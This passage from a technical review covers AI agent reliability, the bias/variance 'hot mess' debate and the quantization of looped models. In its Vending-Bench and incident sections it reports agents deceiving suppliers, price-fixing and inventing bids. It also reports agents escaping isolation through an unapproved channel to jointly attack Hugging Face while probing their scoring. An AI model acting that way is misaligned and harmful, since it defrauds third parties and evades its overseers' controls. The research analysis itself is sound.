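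Inconsistency is hard to measure. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that scores varied between runs on 18% of 50 tasks for a model labelled GPT-Sol and on 46% for one labelled Sonnet. But in another round of runs with the same settings, which used all 87 tasks from which the 50 came, Sonnet's scores varied on only 25.3%.

Consistency should be measured directly rather than inferred from accuracy. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) found that agents' reliability had improved more slowly than their accuracy. The agents tended to choose similar kinds of action from run to run but carried them out in a different order. This can be harmless, but an agent that deletes files before backing them up can lose data.

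### Bias and variance

When a model fails repeatedly, it may make the same mistake each time or a different one. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured the balance between the two to understand how future AI systems might cause harm. A system that skilfully pursues the wrong goal, like the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin, fails consistently, whereas a "hot mess" fails in scattered ways that serve no goal, and the harm it does is more like an industrial accident.

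To separate the two, they split a model's error into bias, which is the error of its average answer, and variance, which is how far individual answers differ from that average. On a four-option question, one can write each answer as four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. If $y$ is the correct answer, $f_r$ the answer on run $r$ and $\bar f$ the average over $R$ runs, then

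$$\underbrace{\frac1R\sum_{r=1}^{R}\lVert y-f_r\rVert^2}_{\text{error}}=\underbrace{\lVert y-\bar f\rVert^2}_{\text{bias}^2}+\underbrace{\frac1R\sum_{r=1}^{R}\lVert f_r-\bar f\rVert^2}_{\text{variance}}.$$

Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the error. For a set of questions, it is the total variance divided by the total error.

| How the model answers | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
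|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same wrong option | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Evenly among all four options | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Right half the time, otherwise one particular wrong option | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Right 90% of the time, otherwise one particular wrong option | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |

In the second row, three answers in four are wrong and each wrong answer has an error of 2, so the average error is 1.5. The average answer is 0.25 for every option. Its squared distance from the correct answer is 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75, and the remaining 0.75 is variance.

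The measure covers only final outcomes, so it is narrower than coherence in the sense used here. A model that misreads the egg problem on half its runs would have high error-incoherence, even if it reasons flawlessly each time from what it has read.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tests included GPQA, MMLU, questions about the models' attitudes to matters such as being shut down, and SWE-bench, in which an agent repairs real software and unit tests check the result. They collected at least 30 samples per question. On GPQA and MMLU, they took three samples with each of ten sets of worked examples, so some of the variance reflects changes in the prompt. Their main figures use a version of the split based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, but the squared-error version gave similar patterns.

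### Longer runs, larger models and averaged answers

The longer a model reasoned or acted, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. This held on every test when the researchers grouped questions by the average length of the model's reasoning.

Reasoning also tends to be longer on harder questions, so runs on the same question were compared, split at that question's median length. The longer runs had clearly higher error-incoherence, although both halves were about equally accurate. On SWE-bench, runs with more actions showed the same pattern.

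Model size had a less clear effect. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy MMLU questions. On the hardest questions, they made fewer errors, but variance accounted for the same or a somewhat larger share of the error. The researchers describe the trend on the hardest questions as noisy.

Ensembling, which means averaging several answers, reduced inconsistency by the amount expected in theory. The researchers drew 320 answers from o4-mini for each GPQA question and found that averaging $E$ of them divided the variance by $E$ and left the bias unchanged. For the model in the table that picks evenly among four options, averaging ten answers would cut error-incoherence from 0.5 to 0.09, but the result would be no more likely to favor the right option. Averaging is also impractical for an agent whose actions can't be undone, such as one that deletes files.

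### Objections to the measure

Error-incoherence is variance divided by error, so it can rise simply because error has fallen. Suppose a model always picks the same wrong option on 20 of 100 questions. On another 20, it is right half the time and otherwise picks one particular wrong option. It always gets the other 60 right. By the values in the table, its total error is 20 × 2 + 20 × 1 = 60 and its total variance is 10, so its error-incoherence is 17%. If further training corrects the 20 consistent mistakes and changes nothing else, the error falls to 20 and error-incoherence rises to 50%, although the model hasn't become less consistent on any question.

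*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a forum post by RobertM, illustrates this point with a hypothetical model that has tiny variance and even smaller bias. The model would count as highly incoherent despite being almost perfect, and RobertM doubts that this should reassure anyone about its goals. Sohl-Dickstein, the paper's senior author, replied that it should reassure people somewhat, because any unintended goal would then differ between runs. But an average over test questions can hide a rare, consistent failure. If scattered mistakes add up to 1,000 units of variance over 10,000 questions, one question on which the model always makes the same mistake adds only 2 units of bias. Variance would still make up more than 99% of the total, so the model would count as highly incoherent even if that one consistent mistake were dangerous.

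RobertM also objected that "incoherence" suggests muddled thinking in general. In a comment under the post, one of the paper's authors agreed that the word had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise term. Sohl-Dickstein called parts of the accompanying blog post sloppy and said the team had revised it, but he defended the paper.

Their dispute about model size is easier to settle. RobertM reads most of the experiments as showing that larger models' errors were equally or more consistent. Sohl-Dickstein points to two settings in which more intelligent systems had clearly more scattered errors. One used small networks with at most 5 million parameters. The other was a survey in which five people ranked AI models, animals, well-known humans and organisations by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Neither is strong evidence about large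 language models. The revised blog post describes the relationship between model size and scattered errors as inconsistent, which fits the data.

The effect of length is better established, but its cause is unclear. Comparing runs on the same question controls for the question's difficulty, but a short argument may support only one or two of the options, while a long one can support any of them. Uncertainty between options may also cause a model to reason for longer. When the researchers used the companies' own settings to make models reason for longer, error-incoherence fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4. This counts against the idea that length by itself increases error-incoherence, although those settings may also give models more chances to correct themselves.

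The researchers ran the study in the summer of 2025, and all the frontier models in it date from that year, so its figures may not describe the agents of 2026.

### A task with no planning

In the puzzle studies, researchers couldn't easily tell whether a model had lost its plan or had failed to carry it out. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, removed the need for a plan. They gave models a dictionary of five-letter words, each with a number from −99 to 99, then supplied words in sequence and asked for a running total. If the words are "apple" (7), "chair" (−3) and "river" (40), the correct answers are 7, 4 and 44.

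Each turn earned credit if it followed from the model's own previous total, even if that total was wrong. A model that wrongly answered 5 after "chair" and then 45 after "river" would get credit for the 45, which is coherent with its earlier answer but incorrect. A second measure was how long a model could continue without any error.

Without a chain of thought, Qwen3-32B was almost always right on the first turn, but fewer than half of its runs were still free of errors by the 15th. At a constant error rate of 1% per turn, about half would still have been free of errors after 69 turns. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on, as the puzzle results had also suggested.

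To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a controlled share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even after a flawless history, accuracy was lower than at the start. This loss was smaller in larger models and almost absent in those with more than 200 billion parameters. But models also made more errors when the history contained more errors, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning, and larger size did not prevent this. The cause may be that models are trained to continue text plausibly, and further mistakes are a plausible continuation of a history full of them.

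Self-conditioning could explain why Claude and DeepSeek, without a reasoning mode, collapsed sooner on the Tower of Hanoi when they could see their earlier moves. Sinha and colleagues found that Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on stayed equally accurate even if every earlier answer was wrong. The models' reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Removing the earlier turns from the history also helped models without a reasoning mode.

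This effect could make runs scatter more as they lengthen, because an early mistake that happens in only some runs makes later mistakes more likely in those runs. However, reasoning models were immune to the effect in this experiment, and Hägele and colleagues still saw scatter increase in such models. Mistakes within a single chain of thought may have different effects from mistakes in earlier turns.

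Chain of thought also greatly increased how much a model could do in a single answer. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't reliably add up more than six values at once. With reasoning, the longest lists that models summed with at least 80% accuracy were:

- **GPT-5:** 2,176 values
- **Claude Sonnet 4:** 432 values
- **Grok 4:** 384 values
- **Gemini 2.5 Pro:** 120 values

These models are also from 2025. Sinha and colleagues note that a long sum can be split into parts and that real tasks can go wrong in many more ways, so success on this test is necessary but not sufficient for reliable work on long tasks.

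METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person would need to do it, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) puts this length at 16 hours or more for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR considers its tasks unreliable for estimates beyond 16 hours.

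### A simulated year in business

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested whether agents could stay coherent while running a simulated vending machine. Each task, such as ordering stock or setting a price, was simple, but agents often did worse over time.

Andon Labs, which created the test, later made it harder. According to Epoch AI's guide to the new version, *Vending-Bench 2*, each run lasts a simulated year and includes dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and refund demands. A model's score is its average final balance over five runs. TechFeed, a Japanese news site, reports that agents start with $500 and exchange 3,000 to 6,000 messages per run, and that Claude Opus 5 reached a record average of $11,181.87. That is about 18% of the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy would earn.

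An average of five final balances hides the spread between runs. Four runs that ended with nothing and one that ended with almost $56,000 would have given the same average. It is also impossible to tell from the final balance what went wrong. *AutoVend* (2026), a later vending benchmark, tries to address this by scoring separate parts of the operation as well.

An agent's balance might stop growing because it keeps making bookkeeping errors, or because it has gradually stopped trying to run the business. Gradual departure from an assigned goal is called goal drift. If a tester knows the goal exactly, the split into bias and variance can show whether repeated runs drift in the same direction, which increases bias, or in different directions, which increases variance.

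Hägele and colleagues tracked this step by step in the small networks mentioned above, which they had trained to imitate a program that moves towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Variance made up a growing share of the error as the runs continued, and larger networks reduced their bias faster than their variance. The networks seem to have learned the goal before they learned to reach it reliably. But the runs differed in their starting points and not through random sampling, so this isn't quite the same as repeating one task. The task is also very different from pursuing a business goal for a year, as an agent might have to.

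### Misconduct that recurs

The vending agents' failures also followed a pattern. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview had deceived others and sought power while trying to maximize their balance. Opus 4.8 still took part in price-fixing, though less than earlier models, and it earned less money. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), posted the following month, describes the next model as a step back towards the earlier behaviour. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 invented supplier bids while setting the record.

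Whether such conduct counts as an error depends on the target. Lying to a supplier may be a success if the target is money, but if the target is honest trading, the same lie repeated over many runs adds to bias. Hägele and colleagues claim that failures will be mostly scattered, but their claim doesn't cover goals that developers rewarded by mistake, and they worry that such goals could cause most of the error as models improve. An instruction to maximize a balance, with no penalty for fraud, sets a goal of this kind.

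Ordinary failures can also recur without being identical from run to run. *ProbeAgent* (2026) sorted 1,244 failures from 22 combinations of model and harness into 536 descriptions of what had gone wrong. Some specific errors persisted when the model or the harness changed, so an engineer could fix a recurring weakness even if nobody could predict which run it would affect. Many of the errors were rare, though, with an average of just over two failures per description.

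### What incident reports can show

Reports from actual use describe conditions that no benchmark reproduces. In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude run a small shop in an office. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) recounts that the shop lost money in the first phase through an accumulation of mistakes and discounts that customers could exploit. Business improved in the second phase, after the companies introduced a newer model, revised instructions, more tools and new roles all at once. Nobody can say which of these changes helped, or whether a second run with the original set-up would have gone better by luck.

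In a more serious case, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, the model repository, in July 2026. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over an unapproved channel. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation scored them.

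The incident is good evidence that failures on long tasks can be organised and sustained. It is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the hot-mess view, because hundreds of agents failing in random directions would not gather around the same unauthorised project. The agents' apparent motive fits the narrower view of Hägele and colleagues, since one might expect models trained to score well to be interested in a scoring system.

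The incident is much weaker evidence about how often failures are organised. The 700 agents could read and copy one another's messages, so their runs were not independent. A few agents might have started the attack and drawn in the rest, so statistically the incident may be closer to one observation than to 700. Copying also removes the benefit of ensembling, which depends on different runs making different mistakes.

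There is also no count of similar groups that worked without incident, so the attack could have been a likely outcome for agents in this situation or something that one group in ten thousand would do. Public reports over-represent organised failures, because an agent needs some competence to do newsworthy damage. Suppose that of every 1,000 runs, 100 fail because the agent loses track of its task and one fails because it attacks a company. If only attacks are investigated, every published report will describe an organised failure, though these make up about 1% of all failures. The one attack may still do more harm than the other 100 failures combined.

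Apparently random incidents have the same problem. Hägele and colleagues cite a news story about a coding tool that wiped a company's database as an example of failure without a coherent purpose. But one deletion isn't enough to tell whether the tool would do the same thing every time in that situation or only once in a thousand runs.

It is equally hard to establish a cause without a comparison group. To learn whether communication led the agents to attack Hugging Face, researchers would need to run many groups of agents on the same evaluation in a sealed copy of the environment, half with the shared channel and half without.

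## Looped models: compression, noise and extra depth in one experiment

Proper comparison groups are easier to arrange for small networks than for deployed agents. Kolawole and colleagues used looped models, which apply the same block of weights repeatedly. They compressed the models, added noise, and ran them for far more loops than usual. The extra loops take the models outside their normal use, although the problems stay familiar.

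### One block, many passes

An ordinary Transformer sends each token through a stack of layers with different weights. A looped model has a state, a list of numbers that it refines by passing it through one block repeatedly. If $x$ is the problem, $z_t$ the state after $t$ loops, $f$ the block and $g$ the part that reads out the answer, then

$$z_{t+1}=f(z_t,x), \qquad \text{answer}=g(z_T).$$

The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) solves hard Sudoku and maze puzzles this way with about 7 million parameters. It fills in the whole grid at once and revises it on every pass. Each pass reads the same weights from memory, so compressing them saves time on every pass.

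But quantized looped models can fail abruptly. Some TRMs pass information between cells using a mixer, a small network with fixed weights, instead of attention. Kolawole and colleagues trained mixer models that, with 4-bit weights, solved about 81% of Sudoku puzzles when each channel had its own scale, but under 8% when all channels in a matrix shared one scale.

An earlier study by much the same group, *What Survives When You Compress a Recursive Reasoner for the Edge?* (Jim, Kolawole and colleagues, 2026), traced this weakness to the mixer's weights. The mixer's widest channel has a range about 21 times that of its narrowest, so a single scale rounds the small weights away, as in the earlier example with one large weight. At that time, the group also believed that rounding noise compounds from loop to loop.

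### The case for accumulating error

Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LoopQ*, give this belief a precise form. Let $e_t$ be the distance between the quantized model's state and the original's after $t$ loops, $q_t$ the new error that quantization adds in the next loop, and $\gamma_t$ the most by which that loop can stretch an existing error. Then

$$e_{t+1}\le q_t+\gamma_t e_t.$$

An early error passes through every later loop and may grow. In Ouro, a language model that runs its whole stack of layers four times, Fang and colleagues measured errors that grew across loops and spiked near the transitions between them. They designed a quantizer that adjusts its scales for each loop and corrects the state at each transition. With weights, activations and cache at 4 bits, the smaller Ouro model averaged 59.0% on five tests using this quantizer and 23.6% using a standard method, compared with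 64.1% before quantization.

These results don't show that the accumulation of errors across loops was the main problem. When the researchers applied the standard method to each of the four loops separately, the average rose to 61.4%, even though errors could still pass from one loop to the next. Much of the damage therefore came from using one grid for loops whose activations differ, which Fang and colleagues list as a separate source of error.

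Ingolfsson, Tahir and colleagues (2026), in *Quantizing Recursive Reasoning Models*, studied TRM, which runs some layers 336 times per puzzle in their Sudoku set-up. Storing weights and activations at 4 bits, with one scale for each whole tensor, cut its accuracy from 84.1% to 0%. They attribute the collapse to a biased rounding error that pushes the model's state in a similar direction each time the layers are reused. In support, they built a version that reuses its weights a seventh as often. After quantization, it got 54% of cells right, compared with 25% for the ordinary version, but still solved only 1.6% of puzzles. They conclude that coarse rounding of activations causes the damage and reuse amplifies it.

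The more recent *Loopy* (October 2026) still treats errors passed between loops as a problem to solve, and describes quantization errors as spreading through the repeated steps.

### A loop that settles in the wrong place

Kolawole and colleagues argue that an error repeated on every loop need not keep growing. Suppose the state is a single number, and each loop multiplies it by 0.93 and adds 0.7. From any starting point it settles at 10, because 0.93 × 10 + 0.7 = 10. If rounding turns the 0.7 into 0.8, it settles at about 11.43 instead. Each loop adds another 0.1 of error but also shrinks the existing error by 7%, until the two effects balance. The table compares this with a loop that doesn't shrink errors, with both starting from the correct value.

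| Loops | Error when the loop settles | Error when nothing shrinks it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.36 | 0.4 |
| 16 | 0.98 | 1.6 |
| 64 | 1.41 | 6.4 |
| 256 | 1.43 | 25.6 |

The paper's title compares the settling loop to a ball rolling into a bowl. Compression slightly shifts the state where the loop settles, as tilting the bowl would shift where the ball rests, and running more loops doesn't change that state. If the loop behaved like a ball on a slippery slope, its state would keep changing.

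Four quantities describe the process:

- **Contraction rate ($L$):** the factor by which one loop shrinks the distance between two states, here 0.93.
- **Push ($\delta$):** the error that one compressed loop makes at the original resting state, as a share of that state's size. Here it is 0.1/10 = 0.01.
- **Sensitivity ($S$):** the push that results from each unit of error in the weights.
- **Room ($\delta^*$):** the largest push that leaves the answer unchanged.

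If $z^*$ is the original resting state and $\tilde f$ the compressed block, then

$$\delta=\frac{\lVert \tilde f(z^*,x)-f(z^*,x)\rVert}{\lVert z^*\rVert}, \qquad \text{displacement}\le\frac{\delta}{1-L}.$$

A push of 0.01 with a contraction rate of 0.93 displaces the state by at most 0.01/0.07, or about 0.14 of its size. In the example, the state moves by this maximum, from 10 to 11.43. If the model rounds the state to the nearest whole number to get its answer, it now answers 11 instead of 10. The answer would have stayed at 10 if the state had moved by less than 0.5, so the room, or the limit on the push, is 0.0035.

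The two accounts have more in common than the dispute suggests. If every loop adds the same error $q$ and $\gamma$ is always 0.93, Fang and colleagues' inequality also gives a limit of $q/0.07$. Ingolfsson and colleagues derive the same kind of bound, although they infer that the loop contracts without measuring it. In their data, the distance between the quantized and original states levelled off at a high value, as it would if the loop had settled on the wrong state. Their evidence for growing error comes from the scores that determine the model's answer, where the distance rose from about 970 to 1,150 over 16 steps. Experiments therefore need to test whether real loops still contract after compression.

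### Thirty-three models

Kolawole and colleagues tested models from five families.

| Family | Models | Task | What repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle reasoners | 24 | Sudoku and mazes | A small block that revises the grid |
| Convolutional maze solver | 1 | Mazes | A block that rereads the maze each time |
| Implicit models | 3 | Classifying images, predicting text | A solver that runs until the state stops changing |
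| Looped language models | 4 | GSM8K | Some or all of the layers |
| Image generator | 1 | Small images | A step that removes noise |

Because 22 of the 33 models are versions of TRM, the experiment covers a narrower range than 33 separate designs would. The researchers compared each compressed copy with its own original on the same problems and hardware, with the same number of loops. They counted a copy as having "survived" if it kept at least half of the original's accuracy at the usual depth, and as having "collapsed" otherwise.

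They also wrote down predictions before the runs that would test them, and they published the failures. Three of the main predictions failed outright:

- A collapsed model's state would lie too far away for the original weights to bring it back.
- A distance measured at one noise level would predict how much noise a model can tolerate.
- The model's own signal that it has finished would favour runs whose states could move further without losing the answer.

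The first failure supported the settling account, because many collapsed states were easy to recover. In 29 of 64 collapsed models, the original weights restored the answer even from the farthest starting point tested, which was 16 times the displacement that compression had caused.

### Running longer

In copies that had survived compression, extra loops rarely widened the gap between the compressed model and its original. The gap would have widened if error accumulated. TRM has three nested loops. The gap widened in none of 22 comparisons along the middle loop and in one of 22 along the slowest. On other hardware with new puzzles, the counts were none and two of 23.

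The fast inner loop was an exception. Three of 22 gaps widened there, the worst by 11.3 percentage points, and Kolawole and colleagues make no claim about that loop. Ingolfsson and colleagues varied the same loop when they looked for accumulation, so the evidence against their account is weakest there.

After 512 of the slowest steps, 14 of 43 quantized models were further behind their originals than after 16. The paper doesn't separate these 14 into surviving and collapsed copies. The gap can widen even in a copy whose error is settling, since in the worked example the error after 16 loops is only 69% of its final value. But the paper's advice that a working compressed model can run for as long as the budget allows is too strong for a copy close to collapse.

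Error clearly accumulated in an image generator using DDIM, a method that starts from random noise and removes a little at each step without adding any new randomness. Nothing pulls its state towards a fixed resting point. With 4-bit weights, a standard measure of the distance between its images and the original model's rose from 40 with 10 steps to 304 with 100. With 8-bit weights, it stayed between 5 and 7. With DDPM, a method that adds fresh noise at each step, and the same 4-bit weights, the distance stayed between 22 and 25 from 50 steps to 1,000.

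Ouro also differs in that its developers trained it for four loops, and even the uncompressed model loses accuracy when run for more. This partly reconciles the two accounts, because much of the evidence in *LoopQ* comes from Ouro. Four loops are also too few to tell the accounts apart by the size of the error, which in the worked example is 0.36 on one account and 0.4 on the other.

### Fixed and fresh noise

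Rounding makes the same error on every loop. To test whether this repetition matters, Kolawole and colleagues compared fixed noise in the weights with noise in the activations that was redrawn at every call. The table shows how many percentage points each of three Sudoku models lost compared with its undisturbed original. HRM, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, is related to TRM and has two repeated blocks. Within each pair, the two kinds of noise left the final states about equally similar to those of the original model.

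| Model | Noise | Loss after 16 steps | After 64 | After 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRM with mixer | Fresh | 7.8 | 3.6 | 1.4 |
| TRM with mixer | Fixed | 6.1 | 5.6 | 6.6 |
| HRM | Fresh | 17.2 | 9.5 | 1.4 |
| HRM | Fixed | 15.1 | 16.9 | 19.2 |
| TRM with attention | Fresh | 25.1 | 21.4 | 16.4 |
| TRM with attention | Fixed | 16.1 | 15.5 | 13.2 |

At moderate levels of fresh noise, extra loops repaired at least part of the loss in all 30 trials. With fixed noise, they repaired part of the loss in 5 of 15 trials on the attention model, but none of it in the 15 trials on the mixer model or the 15 on HRM. The researchers tested an explanation for the attention model's recovery, but the results did not support it. Extra loops stopped helping once fresh noise was strong enough. At the highest level tested on HRM, the loss grew from 53 to 65 points with extra loops.

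The bowl explains only part of these results. Fresh errors partly cancel, so they should displace the state less than a fixed error of the same size. But the state would keep jittering by a similar amount as the steps continue, so the bowl doesn't explain why accuracy keeps improving up to 512 steps. Perhaps each new draw of noise gives the model another chance to reach the right answer to an unsolved puzzle, and the model then stays at that answer. The comparison also changes two things at once, because the fixed noise is in the weights and the fresh noise is in the activations.

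Another test shows that the accumulating bias Ingolfsson and colleagues describe lowers the noise level at which the model collapses, but that collapse can happen without it. Fresh noise with an average of zero has no bias, yet raising its level from 0.2 to 0.5 cut the mixer model's accuracy from 62.9% to 2.3%. The model lost half its accuracy at a noise level of about 0.29 when the noise was fresh, at 0.22 when the activation noise stayed fixed, and at 0.15 to 0.19 when the fixed noise also had a consistent sign.

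The groups also obtained different results on mazes. Ingolfsson and colleagues found that TRM still solved 77.7% with 4-bit weights and activations. Kolawole and colleagues got 0% when they set the activation scale by the largest value seen, and 82.2% when they ignored the most extreme 0.01% of values. As in the studies of ordinary models, "4-bit" alone is too vague to predict the result.

### Finishing with precise loops

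If a collapsed model has only settled into the wrong state, running it with better weights should correct it. In the worked example, the state settles at 11.43, while the correct answer is 10. After 16 loops with the original weights, about 31% (0.93¹⁶) of that gap remains, so the state is 10.45, which rounds to 10. After four loops, 75% would remain and the answer would be 11.

The rate of 0.93 comes from HRM with 2-bit weights, whose late steps were each 0.93 times as long as the one before. This model solved 14% of Sudoku puzzles, compared with 48% for the original. After 16 further steps with 8-bit weights, it solved 45%. The median collapsed model kept 5% of its original accuracy on its own and 96% after 16 steps at full precision. Kolawole and colleagues had predicted that four steps would be enough, but most models needed eight to sixteen.

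They then tested four public language models on 100 GSM8K problems each. "Repaired" means that the second half of the loops ran at full precision.

| Model | Usual loops | Weights | Compressed | Repaired | Original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn, 3.5B | 32 | 4-bit | 33% | 37% | 42% |
| Huginn, 3.5B | 32 | 3-bit | 3% | 40% | 42% |
| Recurrent-OLMo-2 | 32 | 4-bit | 35% | 46% | 41% |
| Recurrent-OLMo-2 | 32 | 3-bit | 2% | 45% | 41% |
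| Ouro, 1.4B | 4 | 4-bit | 7% | 66% | 73% |
| Ouro, 1.4B | 4 | 3-bit | 0% | 0% | 73% |
| Ouro, 2.6B | 4 | 4-bit | 78% | 74% | 81% |
| Ouro, 2.6B | 4 | 3-bit | 0% | 50% | 81% |

With 100 problems, each score is uncertain by about 10 points, so a difference as small as that between 41% and 45% could easily be chance. Huginn's recovery from 3% to 40% is far too large to be chance. Ouro recovered in only some cases, as one might expect of a model that doesn't settle.

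However, the 16 precise loops might have solved the problems from almost any starting state, so the recoveries don't show that the compressed loops helped. In a separate run, the original Recurrent-OLMo-2 scored 44% with only four loops in total. The same concern applies to the puzzle models, whose usual depth is 16 steps. A fairer control would run the precise loops alone from the normal starting state. An attention TRM that ran 224 steps at 3 bits and then 32 at 8 bits solved 91.9% of Sudoku puzzles, 3.8 points more than the original at its best depth, which suggests that compressed loops can help.

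To predict how much each model would gain from finishing steps, the researchers also counted the lost answers that returned when they switched back to the original weights. The predictions had a correlation of 0.997 with the results, which is less impressive than it sounds because the results came from another run of nearly the same procedure.

For practical use, the researchers built a controller that stops when the model signals that it has finished, then adds a few 8-bit loops where earlier tests showed a benefit. Across 20 compressed Sudoku models, average accuracy rose from 61.1% to 75.8%, and the estimated amount of weight data read from memory fell by more than two-thirds. Most of the gain came from collapsed models, and the researchers did not time the system on real hardware. The device must also store both a 4-bit and an 8-bit copy of the weights, which takes more space than the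 8-bit copy alone, so the method suits devices limited by speed rather than storage.

### Predicting which models collapse

A model should tolerate a weight error of up to $\delta^*/S$, where $S$ is its sensitivity to weight errors and $\delta^*$ is its room, the largest push it can tolerate. To measure sensitivity, the researchers add a little noise to the weights, run one loop from the resting state and record how far the noise pushes the state. They don't need to know the correct answers to do this. They then fit a single value of $\delta^*$, 0.344, across 18 models. For the public mixer TRM, which has a sensitivity of 1.74, the formula predicts a tolerance of 0.20, compared with a measured 0.14. For the attention version, which has a sensitivity of 0.69, the prediction is 0.50 and the measured tolerance is 0.80.

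So the formula ranks these two models correctly but understates the difference between them. When the researchers left each model out of the fit in turn, the typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.5 and the worst by a factor of 2.7. The room that would fit each model exactly ranges from 0.17 to 0.89, so a single shared value is only approximate. The push alone separated collapsed models from surviving ones better than the push combined with an estimate of how strongly the loop contracts. The bound $\delta/(1-L)$ is therefore better for explaining the mechanism than for predicting failures. Some of the trained loops also stretch errors in certain directions and still settle, so they don't strictly meet the bound's conditions.

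The effect of quantization also depends on which part of the model is quantized. *Quantizing Looped Transformers* (2026) reports that Huginn fell from 34% to 0% on GSM8K at 4 bits, a much larger loss than in the table. Most of the damage came from quantizing the adapter, a layer at the entrance to the loop. When only the adapter was quantized, the model's token predictions matched the original's 10.5% of the time, compared with 87.9% when only the repeated core was quantized. Kolawole and colleagues quantized only the looped block. If that excluded the adapter, the two studies' results would be compatible.

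### Converged solvers and nearly correct grids

A solver in an implicit model repeats the model's block until the residual, the difference between the state before and after one more pass, is close to zero. In the worked example, the residual at 11.43 is zero, because 0.93 × 11.43 + 0.8 gives 11.43 again. This state exactly solves the compressed model's equation, but that equation differs from the original model's.

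This happened in a model that predicts text. After coarse 4-bit rounding, its residual was 481 times smaller than the original's, but its perplexity rose from 23 to about 2,400. An engineer who checked only for convergence would have preferred the rounded model. A better check is to compare the rounded model's final state with the original's on the same input, which also requires no correct answers.

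Scores for individual cells can hide a failure just as thoroughly. Kolawole and colleagues pruned a quarter of the structure from several puzzle models.

| Task | Cells right, original | Whole puzzles right, original | Cells right, pruned | Whole puzzles right, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 99.5% | 86.8% | 86.4% | 0% |
| Sudoku | 87.5% | 69.1% | 50.0% | 0% |

The pruned maze model labelled 86.4% of cells correctly but solved no mazes. A smaller model made by distillation labelled 87.3% correctly and also solved none. Most cells in a maze are not on the route, so a model can probably label many of them correctly without finding a way through. On a grid of 900 cells, 86.4% accuracy leaves about 122 errors, and a single break makes a path fail.

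Requiring an exact match can be too strict. In the 4-bit maze test with the better activation scale, 82.2% of answers matched the reference exactly, but 98.4% contained a valid path. Checking for a valid path comes closest to measuring whether the parts of an answer fit together.

### From repeated states to written words

A looped language model also has an outer loop, because it repeats its inner loop for every token it writes. When reading correct solutions, the 3-bit Recurrent-OLMo-2 preferred the same next token as the original 71% of the time, but when writing its own, it answered 2% of problems correctly, compared with 42.5% for the original. Its inner loop still settled well enough for precise weights to repair the state, but this did not keep the written solutions from going wrong.

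An ordinary language model has only the outer loop, which need not settle. The text grows with every token, so there is no fixed state to return to, and a wrong word stays unless the model corrects it. Ordinary models can often recover from an altered line, but Lotfi and colleagues found that quantized reasoning models tend to write more and still score lower. The largest looped models that Kolawole and colleagues compressed have only a few billion parameters, and their study included no ordinary language models, so the settling account remains untested on ordinary models.

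## How to build a test that combines the stresses

Researchers have to test both the original and compressed models on familiar and unfamiliar problems, because measuring each stress separately doesn't show how they combine. If compression lowers a model's score by 6 points on familiar problems, and the original model scores 20 points lower on unfamiliar ones, the combined loss might be 26 points. It might also be larger, if compression made the model more fragile than its score on familiar problems suggests. The looped-model experiment combined compression with noise and extra depth, but it used familiar problems.

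### Pruned image classifiers

Early experiments that combined compression with distribution shift used image classifiers. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) pruned networks that sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, training 30 networks at each level of pruning. Removing 90% of the weights lowered average accuracy on ordinary photographs from 76.68% to 72.60%, a relative loss of about 5%. On corrupted photographs, the relative loss ranged from 7.73% for changes in brightness to 40.11% for shot noise, a kind of grain. If the unpruned network classified 30% of the grainy photographs correctly, a relative loss of 40% would be 12 percentage points, about three times the loss on ordinary photographs. The researchers did not test quantized networks on the corrupted photographs.

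Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues (2021), in *Lost in Pruning*, measured the combined effect of pruning and image corruption. They calculated how much accuracy each network lost on corrupted images, then subtracted the unpruned network's loss from the pruned network's. In ResNet20, a small classifier, this extra loss reached about 2 points when they pruned individual weights and 3 points when they removed whole filters.

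They also measured how many weights they could remove before a network scored more than half a point below its unpruned original on the same images.

| Network | Removable weights, ordinary images | Removable weights, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 84.9% | 66.7% |
| VGG16 | 98.0% | 80.9% |
| WRN16-8 | 98.0% | 95.7% |
| ResNet18 (ImageNet) | 85.8% | 63.6% |

Under the strict half-point limit, a small extra loss can rule out a lot of pruning, so these drops look more dramatic than an extra loss of 2 or 3 points. Liebenwein and colleagues advise against pruning at all if unexpected shifts may occur. Retraining the pruned networks on some kinds of corruption reduced the problem but did not remove it.

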